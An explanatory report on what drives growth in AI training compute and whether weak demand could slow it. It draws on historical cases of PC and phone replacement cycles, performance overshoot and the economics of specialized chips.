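# Demand for AI compute: what drives its growth and what could slow it

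## What does it mean for demand, rather than technology, to limit compute?

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to create and run artificial intelligence models. It comes mostly from specialized chips in large data centers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Whether that pace is physically possible depends on power plants, chip factories and training data. Even if it is possible, the growth may not happen if too few people are willing to pay for the resulting AI.

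To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers a little at each step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty trillion trillion. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Inference means running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, so the total can be large.

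The compute stock of a company, or of the world, is all the AI chips it has in operation. Chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Price-performance is how much computation a dollar of hardware buys.

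Forecasters follow training compute because models trained with more of it have fairly reliably turned out better. Regulators use it for the same reason. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Compute is also hard to hide, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers it among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

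Training compute is an imperfect guide to what models can do. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. The commenter Vladimir Nesov added that the very largest Claude models could still have used more. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, not only to more compute. A slump in demand that held compute flat would therefore slow AI progress but not necessarily stop it.

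### Where the growth comes from

The compute in a single training run is the product of four quantities:

*training compute = cost of the chips × computing speed per dollar × length of the run × utilization*

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' top speed that the run achieves. It ranged from 20% to 60% in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

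As a round-number example of the formula, 100,000 H100 chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networking, cost $4 billion. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so together they can perform about 10²⁰. At 40% utilization, they perform about 4 × 10¹⁹. Over a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, took approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

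The same formula works for growth rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute at 5× a year and growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 1.49×. Epoch AI also found that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and that utilization has had a slight upward trend of 1.1× a year, based on only 22 models. Together, gains in chip performance per dollar, run length and utilization multiply to 2.3× a year. In this formula, the remaining 2.2× can only come from growth in spending on chips.

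| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed per dollar | 1.49× | 25% |
| Length of the run | 1.4× | 21% |
| Utilization | 1.1× | 6% |
| Spending on the chips in the run (remainder) | 2.2× | 48% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

(The shares compare logarithms, because the factors multiply rather than add.)

The 2.2× is rough because it is what remains after accounting for the rates above it, which cover different periods. An earlier Epoch AI breakdown, based on trends in leading models since 2018, gives a similar picture. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year, the speed of each chip 1.41× and training time 1.53×. More chips accounted for about 40% of the growth in compute, not counting their rising price. In the institute's 2025 report, spending on the largest cluster grows faster, at about 3× a year. Using that rate in the table gives a total of almost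 7×, which is too high, so the estimates are not fully consistent.

But "about half" understates the role of spending, because a longer run ties up the chips for longer, which costs more. If we count the cost of a whole run, as the Epoch AI dashboard does, spending has grown 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49× gain in price-performance gives 5.2×, very close to the observed total. By this measure, spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth.

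If spending stopped growing, longer training runs could make up for it only briefly. A run of more than about nine months is probably a poor use of chips, because better hardware and methods arrive before it finishes, and Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. Utilization cannot exceed 100%. That would leave only the 1.49× a year from cheaper computation, at which rate training compute would take almost six years to grow tenfold, compared with about 17 months at 5× a year. Growth would slow gradually, since a company that spends the same amount each year still adds new chips to its old ones.

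The formula also leaves out how a developer divides its chips between training and everything else. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Yet most of its models that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days, so nearly all of their time must have gone to serving customers, running experiments and training other models.

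The share may have been steadier for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts annual growth at 2.4× for the computing power behind frontier training runs and 2.3× for the world's stock of Nvidia chips. But Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, when Anthropic's figures begin to matter.

Because developers divide their chips between training and inference, training compute doesn't always rise and fall with sales. A developer with flat sales can enlarge its next training run by taking chips away from inference. One whose sales are booming may have to serve customers for a while with chips that its researchers wanted.

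### What can be built, funded and sold

Suppose a developer wants a training run a hundred times larger than its last. Chip factories and power companies must be able to supply the chips and electricity. The developer must also have the money, either from profits or from shareholders and lenders willing to provide it. Users must eventually pay for what the model does, or the funders lose their money.

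These limits operate at different times. Supply and funding take effect immediately, since a company cannot install chips that do not exist or that it cannot afford. What users will pay matters mainly through funders' expectations, which can be wrong for years. Economists call the demand for chips a derived demand, because buyers want chips only for what the chips help them sell. So the word "demand" can mislead. Record chip orders from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers, could look like booming demand even while the services running on those chips sold poorly.

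In 2024, Epoch AI published a forecast that considered only the supply limit. Training compute was then growing about 4× a year, and Epoch AI asked whether that growth could technically continue to 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training used.

The researchers estimated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. The researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, which would spread out the load. Together these would cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, to roughly 200 times Llama's, or about 6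 gigawatts. That is more than the 1 to 5 gigawatts they thought a single site could get, so a developer would probably have to spread the run over several sites.

They then estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
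| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (the minimum time each training step takes) | Networks like those of 2024 | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The institute concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade, limited first by power and then by chip production. It said that whether anyone attempted one would depend on developers' "willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars", but it did not fully analyze investment in the study.

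Much of that money has since appeared. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure on AI was on track to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI expected the total for all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, close to 1% of world economic output. The largest known data center now holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, over 90 times the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B.

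These sums only partly answer the 2024 question, which concerned one developer and one enormous training run. The trillion dollars covers many companies and every use of AI chips. OpenAI, one of the biggest users, planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Grok 4's training run still used only 1/400 of the compute in the run that Epoch AI judged feasible. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI estimated that if the trend continued, the largest cluster in 2030 would cost about $200 billion. It also considered a case in which AI progress disappoints and the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion. With the same chips and the same length of run, a $30 billion cluster would provide less than a sixth of the compute of a $200 billion one.

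Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and found that funding did not appear to be the immediate obstacle in the summer of 2026. It also noted that the largest developers were planning projects that cost far more than their profits could cover.

Rapid growth looks harder to sustain after 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that together they held 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and grew a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. Sustaining growth of 4× a year would then require the world to more than double its AI capital expenditure every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The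 institute thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically, which would mean buyers were getting a great deal of value from it.

### Two versions of the demand thesis

The claim that demand limits compute has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, compute growth stops unless sales of AI services keep growing. In the weak form, sales growth determines how quickly compute grows.

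The claim that demand limits compute can reasonably mean that spending stops growing and compute growth falls toward the rate at which chips improve. Compute would still grow, because chips get cheaper and a company with a flat budget can buy more computation each year. The claim also needs a time horizon, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build and companies order much of their capacity before they know what it will earn. If compute kept growing through one bad year for sales, that would be very weak evidence against the claim.

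Better evidence for the strong form would be developers cancelling orders after a long stall in revenue, even though chips and power were available. Personal computers and phones may be a precedent, if their performance improved beyond the point where most buyers would pay more for it. Evidence against the strong form would be a company or government that kept multiplying its compute for many years on flat sales. Hyperscalers have so far seemed the most likely to do this, since they can fund AI from older businesses such as advertising and cloud services. But as Epoch AI points out, capital expenditure already takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the buildout. They could maintain their present spending for some time, but doubling it repeatedly would require new income or outside funding.

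Evidence for the weak form would be compute spending that follows sales, across companies and over time. Some of this evidence already exists. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed large new deals for computing capacity with Amazon and Google. By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI.

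It is hard to tell whether demand or supply limits compute, because sales pay for compute, but a company short of chips also needs more compute before it can sell more. Rental prices help to distinguish the two. Prices fall and chips stand idle when too few customers want capacity, while prices rise and customers wait when suppliers cannot keep up. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026. That fits strong demand for a limited supply, and it means that supply, rather than demand, limited compute in those months.

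If compute grew at the same rate through large swings in sales, because chip output or investors' convictions determined its growth, that would be evidence against the weak form. During a shortage, however, a modest fall in orders only shortens the queue, and chipmakers ship as much as before, so sales could weaken for several quarters before any count of installed chips showed the effect.

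## Did personal computers and phones become faster than buyers needed?

For decades, computer makers could count on customers wanting a faster machine every few years. By about 2000, many owners were keeping their computers longer and spending less on new ones, although chips were still getting faster. Perhaps ordinary machines had become good enough for email and word processing. If so, the personal computer is a precedent for weaker demand slowing the growth of computing. But chip performance also began to rise more slowly in those years, which would have affected sales similarly.

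### Disk drives and the idea of overshoot

Performance overshoot occurs when a product's performance exceeds the level most of its buyers will pay more for. Clayton Christensen developed the idea in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) from the history of disk drives, for which he compiled the specifications of every model that any company introduced between 1975 and 1994.

Drives came in successively smaller sizes, with disks 14, 8, 5.25 and then 3.5 inches across. For each size, Christensen compared how fast capacity grew in new drives and in a typical mid-priced computer that used them. He treated the computer's capacity as the amount that buyers demanded.

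| Drive size | First main use | Growth in capacity of new drives | Growth in capacity demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-inch | Mainframes | 22% a year | 15% a year |
| 8-inch | Minicomputers | More than 40% a year | 25% a year |
| 5.25-inch | Desktop PCs | 50% a year | 25% a year |

If drive capacity grows 50% a year and demand for capacity grows 25%, the ratio of capacity to demand rises 20% a year. Because that gain compounds, drives that start with only a quarter of the capacity buyers want would have enough in less than eight years.

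Once large drives hold more than buyers need, buyers start to choose on other grounds, such as size or price. In 1985 Seagate, which made 5.25-inch drives for desktop PCs, showed its customers a 3.5-inch prototype. They had little interest because it held 20 megabytes and they wanted 40 or 60, so Seagate cancelled the project. A newer company, Conner Peripherals, sold 3.5-inch drives mainly for portable computers, whose makers would accept less capacity in exchange for a lighter and tougher drive. By 1988 the small drives also held enough for desktop buyers, and Seagate began selling them.

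So overshoot doesn't mean that people stop buying. They stop paying extra for the quality that engineers have been improving.

Christensen measured demand by the capacity of a mid-priced computer. That capacity reflects what people bought at the prices of the day, so it doesn't separate buyers who had no use for more from buyers who would have bought much more if it had cost less.

The idea also did poorly in a later test. For MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, researchers asked experts about 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had given as examples of the theory. In 60 of them, the experts did not think that established companies had exceeded their customers' needs or were likely to. The experts thought overshoot was infrequent even in computing, where the researchers had expected it to be common because Christensen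 and Raynor had written that PC processors were much faster than mainstream customers could use. Companies often used the extra power to make computers easier for new customers, as Apple did in 1984 when it gave the Macintosh a powerful processor to run its graphical interface.

These are opinions about past events, and some may be mistaken. But Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases themselves, so the sample should have favored their theory.

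### Tredennick's two curves

In *W(h)ither Intel*, an August 1998 column for the trade publication *Microprocessor Report*, Nick Tredennick applied the argument to PC processors, the chips that run a computer's programs. Intel made most of them, and Tredennick thought its business depended on customers always wanting more speed.

He drew a supply curve and a demand curve. The supply curve showed how much performance a fixed sum would buy, which doubled about every two years. The demand curve showed how much performance buyers wanted. It started higher, because early PCs were too slow for what people hoped to do with them, but he thought it probably rose more slowly.

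While buyers want more speed than they can afford, they spend as much as they can, so average prices hold up. Once chips improve enough, some buyers can get the speed they want without paying the top price. As chips improve further, more buyers reach that point and choose a cheaper computer instead of a faster one, so average prices fall.

Tredennick's price figures came from the third quarter of 1998. Intel's slowest current chip, a Celeron, cost $86 and scored 185 on a standard speed test. Its fastest, a Pentium II, cost $589 and scored 368. The fastest chip was twice as fast as the slowest and cost almost seven times as much.

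Tredennick took this large premium as a sign that some buyers still wanted more speed than they could get, and he expected it to grow when Intel released its next chip. But he based his claim that the curves had crossed on the average price of a whole PC, which had fallen steadily through 1996 and 1997. He pointed out that a buyer could step down one or two speed grades, choose a competitor's chip for about 40% less, and spend the savings on more memory and a better display card.

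Neither figure shows whether computers had become faster than buyers needed. A list price shows what Intel asked for its best chip but not how many people paid it. Average prices can fall because new customers have less to spend. If 100 people buy computers at $1,800 and another 50 then enter the market at $1,000, the average drops to about $1,530, even though nobody has lost interest in speed. Tredennick himself noted that PC buyers had changed over time, from hobbyists to businesses to households, and that the demand curve was hard to know.

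### Competing with computers already sold

A personal computer lasts for years, and its processor doesn't slow down with age. Whenever Intel brings out a new chip, it therefore competes with all the chips it has already sold. Someone without a computer gains everything the new machine can do. Someone who bought one three years ago gains only the difference between the two machines, but still has to pay the full price:

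*gain from replacing = value of the extra speed over the years of use − price of the new machine*

The owner can also wait, since the same money will probably buy a faster chip in six months.

*A Dynamic Model of Consumer Replacement Cycles in the PC Processor Industry* (Gordon, 2009) used this reasoning to estimate the replacement cycle of American PC owners, the average time they kept a computer before buying a new one. Sales figures alone aren't enough for this because they don't distinguish first purchases from replacements. Gordon combined data from January 1993 to June 2004 on the shipments, prices and test scores of processors from Intel and its only large competitor, AMD, with telephone surveys of which processor each household owned. If people buy millions of new processors while the number of households with an older type falls, some buyers must be replacing their computers.

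Gordon then built a mathematical model in which households decide each period whether to buy, keep what they have or go without. He adjusted their tastes for speed and price until the simulated sales and ownership matched the real data. The model has two groups of households. About 86% of households cared more about price, and the rest cared more about speed.

Households replaced their computers every 2.71 years on average before 1999 and every 3.65 years afterward. The cycle lengthened from 2.89 to 3.94 years among price-conscious households and from 2.03 to 2.84 years among those that valued speed. A shift in who owned computers could also have contributed to the change in the average, because price-conscious households bought later and kept their machines longer.

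Gordon also simulated what would have happened if chips had improved faster from a given year onward:

| Year | Average replacement cycle | Change if innovation were 25% faster | Change if innovation were 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.14 years | −11.8% | −38.2% |
| 1997 | 2.47 years | −10.8% | −34.2% |
| 1999 | 2.86 years | −9.0% | −30.7% |
| 2001 | 3.30 years | −7.7% | −27.7% |
| 2003 | 3.68 years | −7.4% | −23.0% |

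If innovation had been 25% faster, people would have replaced their computers about three months sooner in both 1995 and 2003, but those three months were a smaller percentage of the replacement cycle in 2003. The percentage matters more to a chipmaker, because annual replacement sales equal the number of owners divided by the length of the cycle. By that formula, the faster innovation would have raised replacement sales by about 13% in 1995 and 8% in 2003.

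These results are consistent with overshoot but don't really test it. In Gordon's model, a doubling of speed is worth as much to a given household in 2003 as in 1995, so people never have enough speed, and the weakening effect must have another cause. Gordon attributes it to innovation slowing as a market matures, which gives owners less reason to upgrade. The simulation also holds prices fixed, although Intel and AMD would probably have changed them if their chips had improved faster.

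Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?*, added the chipmakers' decisions to the model. By 2004, replacements made up 82% of PC purchases, so Intel depended on persuading people who already had a working computer to buy another. When it released a much better chip, many owners upgraded and prices rose. Sales then fell because many owners now had a recent machine, and Intel had to improve its chips again before they would replace it.

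In the model, Intel would have improved its chips 4.2% faster without AMD, although customers would have paid more for them. Even a monopolist has to persuade people who own its older chips to upgrade, and without a rival it can charge more for each upgrade. It would have had less need to innovate if first-time buyers had kept arriving steadily.

A market full of satisfied owners can therefore push a chipmaker to innovate more. In the same model, however, companies innovate more slowly when customers value speed less. If people did lose interest in faster computers, chipmakers would have had less reason to develop faster chips, and weak demand could have caused some of the later slowdown in chip improvement.

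### PC sales after 2000

By 2002 the press was telling much the same story as Tredennick. *PC Makers Hit Speed Bumps; Being Faster May Not Matter*, a *New York Times* article (Markoff, 2002), cited a survey in which 11% of households with PCs planned to buy another within six months, down from 21% in early 2000. Half of PC owners had a home computer at least two years old, the highest share since the survey began in 1994. A Chicago consultant looked at new computers but decided to keep his three-year-old one, whose chip was a fifth as fast. He bought more memory, a digital camera and a CD burner instead, roughly as Tredennick expected satisfied customers to do.

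But the dot-com bubble had burst and the economy was weak, so people had other reasons to put off a purchase. The industry's sales fell by almost 5% in 2001, after growing at least 10% a year since 1990.

Sales then recovered, and worldwide shipments peaked around 2011 at roughly 350 million PCs a year. In November 2012, The Register's *Industry in 'denial' as demand for pricey PCs plunges* reported an estimate that only 6% of desktops and 9.2% of notebooks sold that year were "performance" machines with the latest processors, graphics and storage. Computers costing up to $500 made up more than 45% of each market, and those costing between $500 and $1,000 made up another 45% or more.

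The 6% figure is hard to interpret without an earlier one for comparison. Goettler and Gordon note that few consumers bought the newest and fastest processors even between 1993 and 2004, so top models may always have been a small part of the market.

Longer replacement cycles hurt sales more visibly. The Register quoted Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Barclays Capital, who thought that consumers were keeping PCs for an extra year or two, which could cut annual shipments by 50 to 100 million. That estimate is plausible. If owners bought 350 million replacements a year on a four-year cycle, they would buy 280 million on a five-year cycle and about 233 million on a six-year cycle, even if nobody stopped using a PC. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* reports that Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said in 2016 that the cycle had lengthened from four years to five or six.

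The PC market has mostly stayed below its 2011 peak, apart from a surge during the pandemic, but it hasn't collapsed. Figures from the market-research company IDC imply that companies shipped about 78 million PCs in the third quarter of 2025, about 10% below the quarterly average for a year with 350 million shipments.

### Phones, and the memory shortage of 2026

Americans also began to keep their smartphones longer, replacing them every 23 months on average in 2014 and every 31 months in 2018, according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. With the same number of users, that change would cut annual replacement sales by about a quarter. But the longer wait may not have had much to do with performance. US phone companies were dropping the two-year contracts that had hidden much of a new phone's price, so many customers were seeing the full price for the first time.

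Phone and PC shipments fell sharply in 2026. In the third quarter, smartphone shipments fell 22% from a year earlier to 255.3 million, a record drop (IDC, *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). PC shipments fell 20.1% to 62.7 million (IDC, *PC Market Woes Continue*, 2026). IDC forecast an 11.3% decline in PC shipments for the whole year (EconoTimes, *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead*, 2026).

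The main cause of the fall was a shortage of memory chips, so these numbers don't show that demand for faster devices has ended. Manufacturers were giving priority to more profitable memory for AI and servers, which left less for phones and raised the cost of making them, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026), a news report on data from Counterpoint Research. The third-quarter PC figures somewhat exaggerate the fall, because sellers had stocked up earlier in the year ahead of price increases.

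In August, IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall 16.7% in 2026 and that the average price would rise 27.6% to $581 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). By December, it expected shipments to fall by a smaller 14% in 2026, then by another 12.6% in 2027 to 953 million, the lowest since 2012 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Combining the 14% decline with the August price forecast implies that total spending on phones would rise about 10% in 2026. People were buying fewer phones but paying more on average, partly because manufacturers had withdrawn some of their cheapest models.

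The shortage will also lengthen replacement cycles. If phone sales stayed at the level forecast for 2027 and the number of phones in use didn't change, owners would have to keep each phone about a third longer than at the 2025 rate of sales. A future analyst could easily mistake the longer cycles for overshoot. Counterpoint found that demand had held up better for premium phones than for cheap ones, but this is weak evidence that buyers want more performance, since people who buy expensive phones can more easily absorb a price rise.

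### Other explanations for longer replacement cycles

For PCs, the main alternative to the demand explanation is that new computers stopped being so much better than old ones. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) found that Intel desktop processors' speed on standard tests rose by 58% to 64% a year from 1995 to 2000, depending on the type of task. The rate fell to 33% or 34% from 2000 to 2004, and to between 17% and 25% from 2005 to 2016. A new computer is about ten times as fast as one from five years before if speed rises by 58% a year, but just over twice as fast if it rises by 17%.

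Heat was a large part of the problem after about 2003. Chipmakers had been raising the clock rate, the number of steps a processor takes each second, until their chips became too hot for affordable cooling. They then began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. More cores speed up a task only when programmers can divide it into parts that run at the same time. If a fifth of the task has to run in sequence, adding cores can't make the whole task more than five times as fast.

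Suppose people always replace their computer once a new one is three times as fast. Their taste for speed never changes, so how long they keep a computer depends only on how quickly chips improve.

| Period | Growth in chip speed | Time for speed to triple | Estimated replacement cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58–64% a year | 2.2–2.4 years | 2.1 years (1995), 2.5 years (1997) |
| 2000–2004 | 33–34% a year | 3.8–3.9 years | 3.3 years (2001), 3.7 years (2003) |
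| 2005–2016 | 17–25% a year | 4.9–7.0 years | 5–6 years (2016) |

The rule comes close in all three periods. The match is rough, because three is the number that fits the 1990s best and the last replacement figure comes from Krzanich rather than Gordon. Even so, it makes the longer replacement cycles after 2000 weak evidence of overshoot, because owners may have wanted as large an improvement as before and had to wait longer to get it.

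Slower progress could also explain why so many people bought cheap PCs in 2012. The Register pointed out that a cheap computer performed as well as a top model from two years earlier. In the late 1990s, a new top chip was about 2.5 times as fast as one from two years before. At the later rate of improvement, 17% a year, it was only 37% faster, a difference few people would notice when writing a letter.

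Some of the disappointment around 2002 may have had a similar cause. Markoff reported analysts' estimates that a typical new PC's performance would rise about fourfold in three years, as clock rates passed two gigahertz. The test scores Flamm analyzed imply a gain of less than threefold. Norman Nie, a Stanford political scientist who had helped write a demanding statistics program, was surprised to find that his new computer didn't run it any faster.

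Slower chip progress is a harder explanation to apply to the evidence from the 1990s, when chips were improving at their fastest. If chip speed was growing by 58% a year, the average owner in 1995 replaced a computer when a new one was about 2.7 times as fast. By 1997, the average owner waited until a new one was about 3.1 times as fast, even though PC prices were falling, which should have persuaded people to upgrade sooner. Waiting for a larger speed gain looks like weaker demand for speed, although the change is small and some of it probably came from newer owners who cared more about price.

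The limits on chip speed were economic as well as technical. A desktop processor from Intel ran at up to four gigahertz, while a mainframe processor that IBM sold in 2012 reached 5.5 gigahertz with advanced cooling. Higher clock rates were therefore possible but expensive, and Intel evidently didn't expect enough PC buyers to pay for them.

Tablets and phones took some of the money that might have gone to PCs. In one quarter of 2012, Apple sold 4.9 million Macs and 40.9 million mobile devices. This shift might be a consequence of overshoot. A tablet had less computing power than a good PC, so people who chose one gave up performance for convenience, as buyers of portable computers did with Christensen's small disk drives. But a phone fits in a pocket and makes calls, so people would have wanted one however fast their PC was. The effect on total demand for computing is less clear, because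 phones and tablets need chips too.

The PC market was also becoming saturated. Ownership in the United States rose from 28% in 1993 to 74% in 2004, according to Gordon, which left fewer first-time buyers. That would have slowed sales growth even if every owner had still wanted the fastest machine available. But saturation alone can't explain why existing owners waited longer between purchases.

Personal computers probably did become faster than some buyers needed, particularly those who used them only for simple tasks. But at most a modest part of the change in replacement cycles clearly requires this explanation, because slower improvement in chips explains most of the later change about as well.

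### The risk of calling overshoot early

Tredennick published his warning about 13 years before PC sales peaked. The world had about 500 million PCs in 2002, when Markoff described the industry's troubles. The number in use later passed two billion, according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. Many of the new owners lived in developing countries. In 2002, Intel's president, Paul Otellini, expected those countries to account for half of the industry's growth in units over the next five years.

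Tredennick predicted lower prices and thinner profit margins for Intel, not a fall in the number of computers sold. Lower prices can prolong growth by bringing in people who couldn't afford a computer before, so a market can keep expanding for years after its original customers have all the speed they want.

New software can also make a fast computer useful again. By 2002, spreadsheets, video games and the internet had each revived PC sales after a slump. Intel had come to rely on this pattern, which it called the "digital spiral". Nobody could identify the next use that would revive sales, but that had also been true before earlier revivals.

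A product can therefore overshoot what many customers need while its total sales keep growing. Someone who read Tredennick in 1998 and predicted that PC sales would soon stall would have been wrong for more than a decade. Average PC prices began falling about 15 years before unit sales did. The falling prices were an early sign that some customers had enough speed, but they didn't show when unit sales would fall. A claim of overshoot is more convincing if customers chose cheaper products while the best ones were still improving quickly, because slower technical progress couldn't explain that choice. The same standard applies to claims that AI models are already good enough for most of their users.

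## How did demand for faster chips move to data centers?

PC sales used to fund much of the research and factories behind each new generation of chips. When people began keeping their computers longer, less money was available to improve chips. Sales of chips for phones, and later for AI data centers, then provided much of that money. Cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the growth in AI training compute, so that growth depends partly on continued spending to improve chips.

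### The cycle between sales and better chips

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg called computers a general purpose technology, a product that many industries can use and that keeps improving. The first computers were so expensive that only a few users, such as the military, found them worth buying. Those sales paid for improvements that attracted more customers, whose purchases paid for further improvements.

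Most products soon run out of improvements or new customers. Computer chips kept gaining both for much longer because new software could give the same chip a new job. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip, and Intel designed one that software could adapt to other tasks. By one estimate, processors became about 400,000 times as fast over the next four and a half decades. Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in the ten years to 2017.

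The cycle can also run in reverse. If chips improve more slowly, owners replace their computers less often. Chipmakers then have less money to develop the next generation, which may arrive late or bring smaller improvements. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argued in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) that this had already begun. They cited US government estimates that annual growth in the performance per dollar of general-purpose processors fell from 48% in 2000–2004 to 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013.

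Thompson and Spanuth attribute this slowdown mostly to physical limits, such as the heat that had stopped clock rates from rising. In their account, lower sales and the loss of customers to specialized chips then made it worse.

### When a specialized chip pays

A general-purpose processor, or CPU, has to run any program reasonably well, while a graphics processor, or GPU, is better at doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel CPU that could do 28 calculations in parallel with an Nvidia GPU that could do 3,584 at about a third of the speed, or roughly 40 times as much arithmetic per second. By Nvidia's figures, GPUs sped up one image-recognition network more than 35-fold.

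The disadvantage is cost. A company has to design a specialized chip and prepare a factory to make it, and it has fewer customers to share the expense. To find out when the chip is still worth making, Thompson and Spanuth imagined a buyer with a fixed sum of money. The buyer can get one specialized chip or a series of ordinary chips, replacing each after four years with a faster one. The specialized chip wins if it does more work over the whole period:

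*speed of the specialized chip ÷ speed of the first ordinary chip > (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)*

Here *T* is the number of years the money would last if the buyer spent it on ordinary chips, and *r* is the natural logarithm of one plus the annual rate at which those chips improve. The right-hand side is the average speed of the ordinary chips over those years, as a multiple of the first chip's speed.

*T* depends on how many specialized chips the company makes. In the model, every chip costs $50 to produce. Development adds another $50 to the cost of an ordinary chip, for a total of $100. Developing a specialized chip costs the company $30 million, spread across however many it makes.

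Suppose a company makes 83,000 specialized chips. Each costs about $410, as much as four ordinary chips, so the period *T* is about 16 years. If ordinary chips improve by 48% a year, they are more than 600 times as fast at the end of that period as at the start, and they average about 100 times their starting speed. A specialized chip that starts 100 times as fast as an ordinary chip would therefore only break even.

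If ordinary chips improve by 8% a year, they take much longer to catch up with a specialized chip, so the specialized chip can cost much more and still be worth buying. The company then needs to make only about 15,000 specialized chips.

| Speed-up from specializing | Break-even volume if CPUs improve 48% a year | Break-even volume if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
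| 10-fold | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

The 8% rate may be too low, because economists disagree about how to adjust chip prices for quality. Flamm's speed tests showed gains of 17% to 25% a year after 2005. At 20% a year, a 100-fold speed-up would break even at about 36,000 chips.

A bigger problem is that the model requires chips to last implausibly long. At a volume of 15,000, each specialized chip costs as much as 20 ordinary ones, so the buyer would have to run it for 82 years. A more realistic buyer would replace both kinds after four years and could run many ordinary chips side by side. This buyer would pay up to 100 times as much for a chip that was 100 times as fast, and a volume of about 3,000 chips would be enough to break even. For a chip twice as fast, the break-even volume would be 200,000. Neither volume depends on how quickly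 ordinary chips improve.

So the slowdown in CPU progress probably mattered less than the model implies, at least for work that can be split across many chips. It still made specialized chips less risky, because a company could spend years designing one without CPUs catching up.

Rewriting software adds to the cost. At the paper's estimate of $11 per line, adapting a program of 100,000 lines would cost about $1 million, and adapting Microsoft Office, which has 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million.

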